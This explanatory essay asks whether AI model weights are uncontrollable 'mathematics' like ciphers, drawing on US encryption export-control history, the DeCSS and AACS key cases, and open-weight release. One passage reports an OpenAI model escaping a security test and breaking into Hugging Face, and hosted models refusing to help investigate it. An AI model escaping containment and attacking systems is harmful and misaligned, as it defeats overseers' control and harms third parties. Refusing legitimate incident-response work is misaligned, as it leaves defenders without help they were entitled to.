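# Whether trained AI model weights are uncontrollable mathematics, like encryption algorithms

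## What ciphers and model weights are

Model weights are the numbers inside an artificial intelligence (AI) model that determine what it does. A cipher, or encryption algorithm, is a procedure for scrambling messages so that only someone with the right secret can read them. Computers can copy both easily. Governments once tried to limit the spread of ciphers, and they now debate limits on the spread of weights. The best-known limits on ciphers were the United States' export controls, most of which it gave up in January 2000. Opponents of AI controls often cite that history as a sign that controls on weights would fail too. The strength of this argument depends on how similar ciphers and weights are. The biggest difference is that a person writes a cipher, while a very long computation produces a model's weights.

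### Ciphers and keys

A cipher is a procedure for scrambling and unscrambling a message with a key, a short secret that the sender and the recipient share. One of the oldest ciphers moves every letter forward in the alphabet by a fixed number of places, and that number is the key. With the key 3, CAT becomes FDW, and the recipient moves each letter back three places to read the message. This cipher is easy to break, because an eavesdropper who knows the procedure has only 25 keys to try.

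Modern ciphers use a much more thorough procedure and have many more possible keys. A computer's key is a string of bits (zeros and ones), and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, estimate that breaking a 40-bit key takes about a trillion trial decryptions, which a personal computer in 1992 could do in about a month. Users later came to expect 128-bit keys. The 88 extra bits give about 3 × 10^26 times as many keys, far too many to try unless a flaw in the procedure offers a shortcut.

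The secrecy of the message rests on the key, and a good cipher stays secure even when everyone knows the procedure. The idea goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who published six requirements for military ciphers in 1883. The second was that an enemy should be able to steal the system without causing trouble. In the modern version, security must lie only in the choice of keys, and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge (Petitcolas, 2023, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*). Every user and device has the procedure, so it will eventually leak, and replacing it everywhere is slow, whereas a key is small and its owner can change it quickly.

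Under the principle, designers need only assume that the enemy has the procedure. Civilian cryptographers usually go further and publish it so that outsiders can look for flaws. The Advanced Encryption Standard, one of the most widely used ciphers, was published in 2001 as a document of a few dozen pages. NIST (2023), the US government's standards institute, reissued it with improved wording but no technical changes to the algorithm. A competent programmer can turn the document into working software within days, and if the programmer makes no mistakes, the software will encrypt as well as anyone else's.

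The US government nevertheless treated ciphers as munitions for decades. No law restricted their use inside the country, but a company that wanted to sell an encryption product abroad needed an individually approved licence naming the product and the customer. Businesses wanted strong encryption for internet commerce, while intelligence and police agencies feared losing their ability to listen in. Diffie and Landau recount how the government relaxed the export rules in steps during the 1990s. A 1992 deal sped up approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. In 1996 most of the licensing moved from the State Department to the Commerce Department, and in September 1998 the threshold for easier export rose to 56 bits. Meanwhile MIT Press had printed the source code of one encryption program as a book, and a graduate student had sued for the right to publish his own code online. The rules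 of 14 January 2000 largely lifted the controls on products on general sale, almost regardless of key length, after a one-time government review. They also allowed people to post open source code on the web if they notified the government. Some limits remained, mainly on sales to foreign governments and on products for protecting large communications networks.

### How training sets the weights

Most AI models today are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and passes a number on. A weight is the strength of one connection between units (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). "Parameters" is a wider term that also covers a few learned numbers of other kinds, but in ordinary use "weights" means all of them. A frontier model,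 meaning one at or near the highest general capability of its time, may have hundreds of billions of weights or more.

Nobody picks these numbers by hand. They start out random, and a network with random weights produces gibberish. Training then improves them by repeating one short cycle. For a language model, the computer feeds in a stretch of text and the network predicts what comes next, in the form of a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The training program compares the prediction with the word that really came next. The usual measure of error is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network gave to the right word: an error of 0.7 if p was one half, and 4.6 if p was one in a hundred. The program next works out, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight were slightly larger, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers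 the error:

new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in the weight)

Then it repeats the process with more text. Each step achieves little. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first and longest stage, pre-training, runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which is why developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In a second stage, post-training, developers keep adjusting the weights but use different material and a different measure of success. They may use worked examples, human ratings of answers, or mathematics and programming tasks that a computer can mark.

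Running the finished model to get outputs is called inference. When a user types a question, the computer passes it through the network and returns an answer, ordinarily without changing the weights. Inference requires the weights, a modest amount of code that describes how the layers fit together, and enough computing power, but not the training data or training code.

### A model small enough to print

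A toy model shows the difference between a method and its result. It learns to tell English number words from Italian ones, using ten training words in this order: one, uno, two, due, three, tre, four, quattro, five, cinque. The program below keeps one weight for each letter of the alphabet, starting at zero. It adds up the weights of the letters in a word and labels the word English if the total is above zero, and Italian otherwise. After a wrong label, it changes the weight of each letter in that word by one, up if the word is English and down if it is Italian.

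```
weights = {letter: 0 for letter in "abcdefghijklmnopqrstuvwxyz"}
for round_number in range(4):
    for word, answer in examples:         # +1 for English, -1 for Italian
        total = sum(weights[letter] for letter in word)
        guess = 1 if total > 0 else -1    # predict
        if guess != answer:               # measure the error
            for letter in word:
                weights[letter] += answer # adjust
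```

The first word, "one", has a total of zero, so the program wrongly labels it Italian and raises o, n and e to 1. The next word, "uno", now has a total of 2 and gets the label English, also wrongly, so u, n and o each go down by 1. In the first round the program mislabels six of the ten words, in the second three, in the third two and in the fourth none. These are the weights it ends with, from a to z:

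```
-1  0  0  0  1  2  0  1  0  0  0  0  0
-1  2  0 -1  0  0 -1 -1  0  2  0  0  0
```

Anyone who knows a little programming can read the code, see what it is for and write it again from memory. But someone who found the 26 numbers without the code would have no reason to connect them with Italian, or with words at all. With the code, a reader can still work out that w, f and o count towards English. This kind of reading mostly fails in a network with many layers and hundreds of billions of weights, and researchers can so far explain only parts of what such weights do.

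The numbers also depend on the data. The toy model labels "seven" correctly but takes "six" for Italian, because none of the letters in "six" ever moved from zero. Of the ten English and Italian words for six to ten, it gets only three right. More words and more rounds of training would help, and the method would stay the same. (It is the rule of the perceptron, a one-layer ancestor of today's networks from the 1950s. Large models use the finer adjustments described above.)

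### Four things that "the AI" can mean

People who talk about copying, publishing or restricting "the AI" may have any of four things in mind.

| | In the toy example | In a large language model | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | Eight lines of code | The network's architecture, the learning algorithm and the code that runs them | General ideas are in published papers; leading companies keep their own code and recipes secret |
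| Training data | Ten words with labels | Text, images and other material, much of it from the web | Some collections are public; most companies do not release their final selection |
| Weights | 26 whole numbers | Hundreds of billions of numbers or more | Depends on the developer's choice |
| Outputs | The label "English" | Answers, code, pictures | Whoever uses the model |

*Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) describes how the four connect. Training code turns training data into weights, and inference code uses the weights to turn a user's input into an output. The paper lists eight components in all, including the chips and the people who do the work. It criticizes policymakers for tending to treat openness as a single property of a model, when a developer can publish some components and withhold others.

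Having one of the four does not give a person the others. Someone with the method and the data must still pay for the computation to produce the weights. Someone with the weights can run the model at once but cannot recover the data or the method from them. *Open-Access AI* (2024), an earlier essay by the same three authors, compares the weights to a cake, which nobody can take apart to learn exactly what went in and how the baker made it. Training compresses the data and permanently discards much of it. An outsider with the weights of Meta's Llama 2 model could adjust them, but could not have used them to build its much better successor, Llama 3.

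Nobel and colleagues also liken a model's architecture to a building's blueprint and its weights to the furniture, which determines how people use the rooms. The comparison correctly separates the two but makes the weights sound optional. An unfurnished building still provides shelter, whereas an architecture without trained weights does nothing useful.

A cipher, by contrast, consists entirely of a method. It has no training data, and people can use the published procedure without first running a large computation. A cipher's key differs from model weights, although both are strings of digits that their owners may want to keep secret. A computer can generate a random key instantly, and a user who loses one can make another. If a company's weights leak, anyone with the file has the model, and the company cannot undo that by generating new numbers.

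### Hosted and open-weight models

Developers choose how much of a model to release. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's computers. Users send requests and receive outputs through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Anthropic's Claude models work this way, as do most of OpenAI's. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it a little further on their own material, but the altered weights also stay on the provider's computers. The provider can filter requests, watch for abuse, correct a fault for every user at once, or switch the model off.

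An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The weights are stored as an ordinary file. At two bytes per weight, 500 billion weights take up one terabyte, which fits on a consumer hard disk. Running a model of that size is harder. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to serve and fine-tune. A user who has both can run the model without the developer's knowledge and change it at will.

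News reports often call such models "open source", which usually overstates what the developer has released. Open source software comes with its human-readable source code and a licence that lets anyone use it for any purpose. Meta published the weights of its Llama models with code for running them, but without the training code or data, and its licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model under a much freer licence. A few projects release weights, data and code together. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that the weights matter most for governance because they are the part people need to repurpose a model. That seems right for the question of whether a model can spread, since a copy of the weights works the same with or without the training data.

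A developer can publish the weights of a hosted model at any time, as Tse and colleagues point out, but cannot withdraw an open-weight model once others have copies. They are not opponents of open release, since some of them work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models. Websites can take down the files they host, which deters casual users, but the developer has no access to the copies on other people's disks.

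## What "you can't ban math" claims

Nobody can recall weights once they are public, but people who say "you can't ban math" usually mean more than that. They mean that governments cannot control weights at all, because weights are only mathematics. Few of them spell the argument out. In full it would run roughly like this:

1. Model weights are mathematics.
2. Anyone can write mathematics down or work it out again.
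3. Governments cannot control what anyone can work out again.
4. Therefore governments cannot control model weights.

The argument works only if "mathematics" keeps one meaning throughout. In the first premise, the word has to cover a particular file of numbers, but in the second it has to mean something like a theorem or a published procedure, which a student can learn and write out again. The toy model's 26 weights fit both meanings, since anyone with the eight lines of code and the ten words can produce them instantly on a laptop. Frontier weights don't fit both, because training them again costs so much that only a few very rich organisations could do it.

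Encryption itself relies on calculations that outsiders can't feasibly do. RSA, a widely used system, has a public key for encrypting messages and a private key for decrypting them. The public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who knows the two primes can read the messages. The product determines the primes, and textbooks explain how to look for them, but with a long enough key the search takes more computation than anyone can carry out. A number can therefore be defined entirely by mathematics and still stay secret because it is too hard to compute.

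### Who has made the argument

The best-known version comes from "Why AI Will Save the World", a June 2023 essay by Marc Andreessen, the Netscape co-founder who now runs a16z, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI. *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (Andreessen and Casado, 2023) presented the essay as an answer to fears about AI, real and imagined. Andreessen dismisses four of the five risks he discusses but accepts the fifth, that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. He objects to banning AI as the remedy. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023), he contrasts AI with plutonium, which is hard to come by, and calls it "the easiest material in the world to come by – math and code". He adds that the cat is already out of the bag.

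He adds that people can learn to build AI from free courses, papers and open source software. He argues that stopping all of this would take a world government that monitored every computer, which would leave no society to protect.

Andreessen made the point more briefly in a March 2024 post, quoted by Hays (2024) in *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen's argument*: "Restricting AI means restricting math, software, and chips". Including chips seems inconsistent with the essay, because chips are more like plutonium than algebra in that they are physical objects that a few companies make in very expensive factories.

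In December 2024 he told a related story on the journalist Bari Weiss's podcast. He said he had met Biden administration officials earlier that year and objected that universities everywhere already taught the mathematics of AI. By his account, they replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same with that mathematics. If his recollection is accurate, both sides were talking about training methods, the part of AI that most resembles a published cipher. The nuclear comparison does not help his case much, because several countries worked out the physics for themselves, and the difficulty of getting plutonium or highly enriched uranium was what held back most would-be bomb makers.

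The slogan returned after June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models. *YOU CANNOT BAN MATH, SOFTWARE, OR PHYSICS*, an essay written in response, groups that order with three other policies: making 3D printers refuse to print gun parts, weakening end-to-end encryption, and labelling AI-generated content. It concludes that "Mathematics cannot be restricted". Yet the order concerned hosted models, and Anthropic did switch both of them off. The essay actually objects that switching them off achieved nothing useful, which is different from saying that it could not be done.

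### Three meanings of "cannot"

The plainest meaning is that a control would fail because weights would spread whatever the law said. Relevant evidence includes how often weights leak, how much it costs to make something equivalent, and how easily the authorities can find people who break the rules. The claim also depends on what counts as failure. In a 2013 memo quoted in *YOU CANNOT BAN MATH, SOFTWARE, OR PHYSICS*, the US Department of Homeland Security and a regional intelligence centre wrote that a ban on 3D-printed weapons "may deter, but cannot completely prevent their production". The essay treats this as an admission that such a ban cannot work, but hardly any law completely prevents what it forbids. A rule that kept a dangerous capability from most criminals, or delayed it by two years, might be worth having even though it would fail by the essay's standard.

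Other opponents object to controls even if they would work, because they hold that a government has no right to this kind of power. *America Should Out-Open China* (2026), by the cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center, takes this view. It treats open AI, strong encryption and cryptocurrency as part of one fight over whether lawful technology may exist that the government cannot cut off. The group admits that such technologies will help criminals as well as dissidents, but it considers concentrated power the greater danger and wants the state to punish harmful acts instead of controlling everyone's tools in advance. No record of leaks could settle this dispute, because the relevant questions are what constitutional law allows, how intrusive enforcement would be, how governments have used similar powers before, and how bad the harm could get. Severity matters because punishment afterwards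 is a poor answer to an attack that kills a great many people.

A control may also be pointless if the people it targets already have something just as good. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that open-weight models are partly available already and that one country acting alone is unlikely to contain them. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted more than two million by 2025. But many of those are adaptations of others, and the count does not show whether any matches the model a government wants to restrict.

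*YOU CANNOT BAN MATH, SOFTWARE, OR PHYSICS* offers a closer comparison. Sixteen days after the June order, Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.AI, reported that its latest model came close to Anthropic's Mythos at finding security bugs. Zhipu has usually published its weights. If the model is that good, the order protected little in this field. But Zhipu trained its own model, with money and chips that few organisations have, so its success is evidence only that a strong competitor can catch up.

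Both essays add that a control attackers can evade hurts the people who obey it. Coin Center's example is a break-in at Hugging Face by an OpenAI model that had escaped from a security test. When Hugging Face investigated, the hosted models it tried first refused to process the attack commands, so it finished the investigation with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model running on its own computers. The filters on hosted models did hinder the investigation, but the attacker was a model from a company that hosts its models, and it had not needed open weights.

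### The surveillance argument

Andreessen's remark about monitoring every computer combines these objections into an argument stronger than any one of them. In this argument, mild controls would fail because people can copy and run weights in private, while controls strict enough to succeed would require the government to watch private computers, which no free society should accept. The argument does not depend on weights being mathematics, and would apply equally well to music files.

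How far the claim that "you can't ban math" holds depends on what the government is trying to stop. To keep people from running a file that millions had already downloaded, it would have to search their machines. Gomes notes that free programs let people run compressed versions of open-weight models on consumer hardware, where no cloud provider can see what they do.

Training a frontier model, by contrast, takes far more equipment, which only a few places have. Epoch AI, a research group whose figures Gomes cites, found that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in clusters of GPUs, the chips used for AI, and China about 15 per cent. Inspectors could visit large data centres without searching anybody's laptop, though they would miss some chips. Gomes reports that US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips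 between October 2024 and May 2025. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, enough for a lot of useful work but well short of the tens of thousands used to train a leading model. Gomes doubts that restricting access to weights will work and favours safeguards built into the chips.

### If everything is mathematics

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputed the first premise at a conference in San Francisco in November 2024. He asked, "Isn't your brain just math?" and pointed out that a neuron also adds up signals and fires. He said the same reasoning would mean nobody should have been afraid of Hitler, because "the whole universe is math."

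According to Hays, Amodei was answering people who use the phrase to dismiss AI's dangers. Andreessen does not quite do that in the passage about plutonium, since he grants there that people will misuse AI. He comes closer elsewhere in the essay, when he calls fears of an AI catastrophe "a conspiracy theory about math and code". The critic Alan Jacobs, in his marginal notes on the essay, complains that its account of what AI is keeps changing. Early on, Andreessen describes AI as infinitely patient and compassionate, but when he turns to danger, he describes it as just code that wants nothing. He also predicts that AI will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it is harmless.

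Amodei's reply also works against the argument about control. If "mathematics" is broad enough to include brains and dictators, then weights are mathematics, but the second premise is false, because nobody can write out a brain or rederive one. Governments also routinely control many things that are mathematics in this sense. If "mathematics" means something narrower, anyone making the argument has to show that weights fall under it and explain why that makes them uncontrollable.

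Defenders of the slogan can fairly reply that even a perfect mathematical description of a brain or a lump of plutonium does not give anyone the object itself, whereas a weights file consists entirely of numbers, so anyone who copies them has the whole thing. This difference explains why copying is so much harder to police than the movement of metals.

Model weights are numbers, but so is every other digital file. A computer stores a film as a string of bits, which can be read as one very large whole number. The same is true of a company's secret designs, a classified report or an image of child abuse. Laws restrict what people may do with all of these files without banning mathematics. If weights were beyond the reach of law because they are numbers, these other files would be too. AI companies themselves rely on trade-secret law to protect their unreleased weights and training code.

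Such laws vary widely in how well they work. Pirated copies of a popular film may be online within hours of its release, while some trade secrets last for decades. Both are numbers, so being a number cannot explain the difference. Success depends far more on how many people have a copy, how many others want one, and whether the holders gain by keeping it to themselves.

### Illegal numbers

Programmers once tested the idea of a forbidden number. Film companies scrambled their DVDs with CSS so that only licensed players could play them. In October 1999 someone anonymously released DeCSS, a program that undid the scrambling. The film industry sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that bans tools for getting round copy protection. According to PrimePages' *illegal prime*, the defendants included people who had printed the code on T-shirts.

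In 2001 the programmer Phil Carmody turned DeCSS into a prime number. He compressed the program into a small file and read the file as a single whole number, *k*. Then he looked for a prime of the form

N = k × 256² + b

Multiplying by 256² adds two empty bytes to the end of the file, and adding *b*, a number from 0 to 65,535, fills them. The software that unpacks the file ignores these bytes, so every choice of *b* gives back the same program. The resulting numbers have 1,401 digits, and about one number in 3,200 of that size is prime. Carmody could therefore expect about twenty primes among his 65,536 candidates, and *b* = 2083 gave him one. PrimePages records that he also found a longer prime by adding more bytes. It was big enough for a list of the largest known primes, so mathematicians had a reason unrelated to films to publish it.

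Encoding DeCSS as a prime number did little to change its legal status. The US court's order covered "any computer program, file or device that may be used to decrypt" DVDs, and the legal news service Out-Law asked whether a number could be any of those things. But the order defined the banned code by what it did, so a file that unpacks into DeCSS seems to fit whether or not its digits form a prime.

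A much shorter number, a 128-bit (16-byte) key, caused more trouble in 2007. It was one of the keys for AACS, the system that protected the successors to the DVD, and a forum user published it in February. In April the body that licensed AACS began telling websites by letter to remove it. Digg, a popular site where users voted on news stories, complied on 1 May. Its users responded by posting the key everywhere they could, and Digg gave up removing it. A Google search found nearly 300,000 pages with the key the next morning and almost 700,000 by the end of the week. People put it in songs and on T-shirts, and one designer turned it into the colours of a flag.

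In *Why the 09ers Are So Upset*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Edward Felten explained the anger over the key. He wrote that a film is somebody's creation, but this key was an integer picked at random, and it seemed deeply wrong to let a company own one. *Copyrighting "Numbers"*, a reply to Felten, calls the point trivially true because every copyright claim is a claim on a set of numbers. One of Felten's readers added that such claims oppress nobody because there are so many numbers. There are about 3 × 10^38 128-bit numbers, so if companies owned a million of them, the chance of hitting one by accident would be less than one in 10^32. On this view, the offence is pointing to a number and telling people what it opens.

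The letters relied on the DMCA's ban on circumvention tools, not on a claim of ownership, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a key is a tool. Metzger (2007), in *can a random number be subject to a takedown?*, thought it was not, since nobody can run a bare number as a program. Felten (2007), in *You Can Own an Integer Too*, mocked the industry's reading by offering each visitor a new random number and using it to encrypt a copyrighted haiku, which by the industry's logic made the number a circumvention device. His example also shows how a previously unimportant number becomes legally important because of what people can do with it. A law on model weights would likewise single out certain files for what they enable.

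These cases show that a law can apply to a number and still fail to stop it from spreading. They give less support to the claim that numbers can't be controlled because anyone can work them out again. Nobody could have guessed the AACS key. The forum user found it in his own computer's memory while a disc was playing, because every licensed player had to work out the key to show the film. The industry then changed the key for new discs, but users reported extracting the replacement from a preview disc a week before those discs went on sale. The first key was also very easy to pass on because it was so short. A one-terabyte file of weights is about 60 billion times as long and so harder to share, though people often share films, which are also large files. The more important difference is that the film industry had to sell its customers machines that could produce the key, whereas users of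 a hosted model never have the weights on their own computers.

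## Whether encryption really escaped control

The US government tried to contain strong ciphers and the mathematics got out anyway, as the popular account says. But for most of the 1990s, ordinary computer users in the United States and abroad had weak encryption or none, partly because of the export rules.

### A cipher short enough to wear

Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described RSA in 1977. Its central operation takes one line:

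c = m^e mod n

Here m is the message written as a number, c is the encrypted version, e and n form the public key, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. The recipient reverses the operation with a private number, d, by computing m = c^d mod n.

Take the primes 61 and 53, so that n = 3233, and let e = 17. Computers store the letter A as 65, so encrypting it means working out 65^17 mod 3233. The full power has 31 digits, but nobody needs to write it out, because taking the remainder after each multiplication gives the same answer:

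```
  65 × 65    leaves   992    (65^2)
 992 × 992   leaves  1232    (65^4)
1232 × 1232  leaves  1547    (65^8)
1547 × 1547  leaves   789    (65^16)
 789 × 65    leaves  2790    (65^17)
```

The encrypted letter is 2790 and the private number is 2753. Computing 2790^2753 mod 3233 recovers the original letter, 65. This works because 17 × 2753 is one more than a multiple of 60 × 52, where 60 and 52 are the primes 61 and 53 minus one, so anyone who knows the primes can find the private number. An eavesdropper could factor 3233 by hand. Real keys use the same steps with primes hundreds of digits long.

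This small key comes from a March 1995 post to the cypherpunks, a mailing list for people who wanted everyone to have strong encryption. The post, Adam Back's *perl hackery, export-a-crypt-system* (1995), contained a working RSA program in five lines of Perl, a programming language. The program left the long arithmetic to a calculator program called dc. Less than nine hours later, another subscriber, Hal Finney, posted an explanation of the code, although he said he didn't know Perl well. Back wondered whether an American who put the program at the foot of his emails could be prosecuted for exporting arms. He pointed out that the same person could presumably write it on paper and mail it, or read it out over the phone.

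Shorter versions of the program followed. Software Heritage, an archive of computer code, credits Joel Furr with the idea of printing the program on a T-shirt. In August 1995 the sellers announced that they had shipped more than 500 shirts (*Over 500 'Munitions T-shirts' Shipped!*, 1995). One design carried the program as a barcode, which Merriman scanned with a hand-held reader after some fiddling (*RSA T-shirt*, 1995). Richard White's wife, a tattoo artist, tattooed the code on his forearm.

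It is doubtful that the shirt was ever officially classified as a munition, although the sellers advertised it that way and *RSA munitions T-shirt*, a later blog post, repeats the claim. *BIO-MUNITION* (1995), the post that announced the tattoo, mentions a long argument on the mailing list about whether the government would ever classify anything so silly.

The government eventually ruled on the program itself. Peter Junger, a law professor who was suing over the export rules, had his lawyers submit several pieces of code to the Commerce Department in 1997. Junger (1997) reports in *Developments in the Junger suit* that officials required an export licence for a three-line version of Back's program. They did not require one for three short programs that implemented the one-time pad, a cipher that uses a random key as long as the message and is unbreakable if the key is never reused. They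 also did not object to his web links to encryption programs on foreign servers. When he asked about all programs that use a given algorithm, they replied that they could not classify an algorithm in general. In practice, they were regulating individual pieces of software, and not very consistently.

### Books and disks

Officials also treated code printed in a book differently from the same code on a disk. The State Department allowed the export of Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which had the source code printed in it. But in 1997 the Commerce Department ruled that the accompanying diskette needed a licence (Karn, 1997, *updated web pages in my case*).

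Phil Zimmermann made use of this difference. In 1991 he released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program he had written for encrypting email. Copies soon went abroad, and prosecutors opened a criminal investigation that lasted for years before they dropped it. During the investigation, in 1995, MIT Press published the source code as a book, printed in a typeface that scanners could read easily. Zimmermann (1995), in *Author's preface to the book*, explained that the government would find it politically difficult to stop the export of a book that anyone might find in a library. By September a mathematician in Bremen was rebuilding the program from the printed pages. Hortmann (1995), in *new source of PGP sourcecode*, noted that the book had no export clearance yet, but that international booksellers seemed to take no notice.

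In 1997, the printed source code for PGP version 5 filled twelve volumes and more than 6,000 pages. Over 70 people across Europe spent more than 1,000 hours scanning and correcting it, according to *Historical copy of PGP 5.0i for sale* (2008), a blog post about the project. By the time they finished, at a hackers' festival in the Netherlands, somebody had already put an electronic copy on a Dutch server, as The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reported. The volunteers did the work to produce a version that people outside the United States could use legally.

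These episodes show that the government could not keep a published cipher inside the country, and that a usable product needs much more than a cipher. RSA could be written in five lines of code, but PGP also had to manage keys, compress files, work with common email programs and run on Windows and the Macintosh.

### Counting foreign products

Foreign companies could develop encryption products without American code. Researchers tried to count these products in two surveys published seventeen years apart. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) updated a list that a security company had started in 1993. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the count when American and British officials were calling for backdoors, built-in ways for the police to read encrypted data.

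| | Hoffman and colleagues, 1999 | Schneier and colleagues, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Products from outside the US | 805 | 546 |
| Countries outside the US | 35 | 54 |
| Main sources | The older list, calls on mailing lists, trade magazines, web searches | Readers of a security blog and newsletter, Wikipedia, app stores, web searches |
| Strength | At least 167 used ciphers stronger than the 56-bit standard | No difference in advertised strength between US and foreign products |

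Neither team claimed to have found everything, so the fall from 805 to 546 does not mean encryption became scarcer. Schneier and colleagues think fewer products were needed once people anywhere could download the same ones. Forty-four per cent of the foreign products they found were free.

Given the surveys, it is hard to argue that foreigners who wanted encryption in 1999 had to buy American products. But Schneier and colleagues go further and say that the 1999 survey showed the export rules "did nothing" to reduce availability. A count of products can't show that, because nobody knows what the count would have been without the rules. It might even have been lower, since the rules may have helped foreign companies compete. Hoffman and colleagues cite Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, which got into internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get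 in American browsers. Within about four years it had half the European market. Hoffman and colleagues also had an interest in the result, because Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the research, and two of the five authors worked for a company that sold security software.

A count of products also doesn't show how well they worked. Finney spotted at once that Back's program always encrypts the same text in the same way, so an eavesdropper can guess a message, encrypt the guess with the public key and see whether the results match. The small key above handles one character at a time, which leaves at most 256 guesses for each. Finney did not consider this a major hole, and modern software avoids it by mixing random data into the message, but a programmer working from the formula alone could easily miss the problem.

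Commercial products had worse problems. A committee of the National Research Council, which Congress had asked to study encryption policy, read the brochures and manuals of some foreign products. The council's *Export Controls* (1996) describes a British product that used a 56-bit cipher but accepted single-character keys. Its manual only recommended using at least six characters. Because the program ignored capital letters, a six-character key had about 2 billion possible values, one five-hundredth as many as the 40-bit keys in exported American software. American products were not reliably better. The committee cites a magazine reviewer, not an expert in cryptography, who got into the protected files of four out of eight popular American programs in under two hours.

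### Weak encryption by default

Diffie and Landau draw on the same history as the sceptics but emphasise export controls. When academics began publishing on cryptography in the 1970s, the government sought the kind of legal control over their work that it claimed over nuclear secrets. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hoped that an expert committee would recommend legal restraints, but the committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily send the agency their papers. The government still controlled which products companies could export. Diffie and Landau judge this power "remarkably effective in diminishing the use of cryptography", at home as well as abroad.

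The export rules affected Americans because of the way companies sell software. A licence took weeks or months, often longer than a business would take to buy a major computer system. The rules also required a company to name the final customer, which it usually could not do when selling through wholesalers and shops. Companies could not sell mass-market software on those terms, and the 1992 deal on 40-bit keys gave them an alternative.

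Many companies sold the weak 40-bit version to everyone, although they could in principle have sold a strong version at home and the weak one abroad. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and few American buyers cared enough about security to justify a second version. The National Research Council's committee found that writing the second version cost relatively little, but marketing, supporting and maintaining it cost much more. The two versions also had to work with each other, and foreign customers could tell they were getting second best because a stronger version existed.

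Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the time, offered Americans a boxed copy with 128-bit encryption or a download with 40-bit encryption. The download was limited to 40 bits because foreigners could get it too. Most Americans took the download, which was more convenient. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace it with a stronger one, but the committee expected many never would.

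Forty-bit keys gave little protection. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, took eight days to break a message encrypted by Netscape's browser, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. The following January an MIT undergraduate also broke one in eight days, with a single graphics computer that cost $83,000. That computer would have needed 15 days to try every key, so a personal computer in 1992 would probably have needed longer than the month that Diffie and Landau estimate. The committee found no technical reason for choosing 40 bits and concluded that the figure was probably a political compromise.

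Even encryption this weak could have caused trouble for the NSA if enough people had used it. Diffie and Landau point out that interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording. An agency can spend eight days on one important message, but it cannot do that for millions of messages to find out which ones are important. The NSA therefore had good reason to care about the default settings of ordinary software, even if no competent spy would have relied on them.

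### How much the rules were to blame

The committee thought both sides were partly right. It accepted that the controls had slowed the use of encryption around the world, because American products dominated the market and very few foreign companies built encryption into general-purpose software. Most of the products in the surveys did only one job, such as encrypting files, and people use separate security programs less often than features built into their word processor or browser. *Department of Commerce Releases Study on the International Market for Encryption Software* (1996) reports that a joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA also found that export controls were slowing the market, though the NSA had an interest in showing that its policy worked.

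But perhaps few people wanted encryption in the first place. The committee noted that Americans, who could legally use any cipher, seldom encrypted anything either. The export rules had weakened the software sold to Americans too, though, which makes this less convincing as evidence of low demand. Diffie and Landau themselves name causes besides politics, saying that companies were slow to pay for encryption because it was hard to fit into existing systems and brought little benefit until nearly everyone had it. Even after the rules had changed, they called the encrypted share of the world's communications "minuscule".

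Some cypherpunks came to a similar view. James Donald, who had written an encryption program, commented on the blog post about PGP 5 that their movement had produced plenty of tools but found that nobody wanted tools they had to think about. He argued that people would use encryption when it was built invisibly into something they already wanted, as it was in Skype. The blogger blames the government and thinks it won the larger fight. Counterfactual claims like this are hard to test, but if the export rules had been the only obstacle, encryption should have spread much faster once they were gone.

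### Who got strong encryption anyway

The rules did little to stop people who badly wanted strong encryption. The committee reported that some foreign targets of American intelligence already used ciphers that were unbreakable in practice, and that major powers tended to make their own. It also guessed that hundreds of thousands of people had the skill to download encryption software from the internet.

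Schneier and colleagues likewise argue that a law requiring backdoors in American products would mostly affect people who did not worry enough about surveillance to switch, since a careful criminal could use one of the hundreds of foreign products instead. This is a strong objection to a law aimed at criminals, but it also implies that a government can weaken the encryption most people use by regulating a few large companies.

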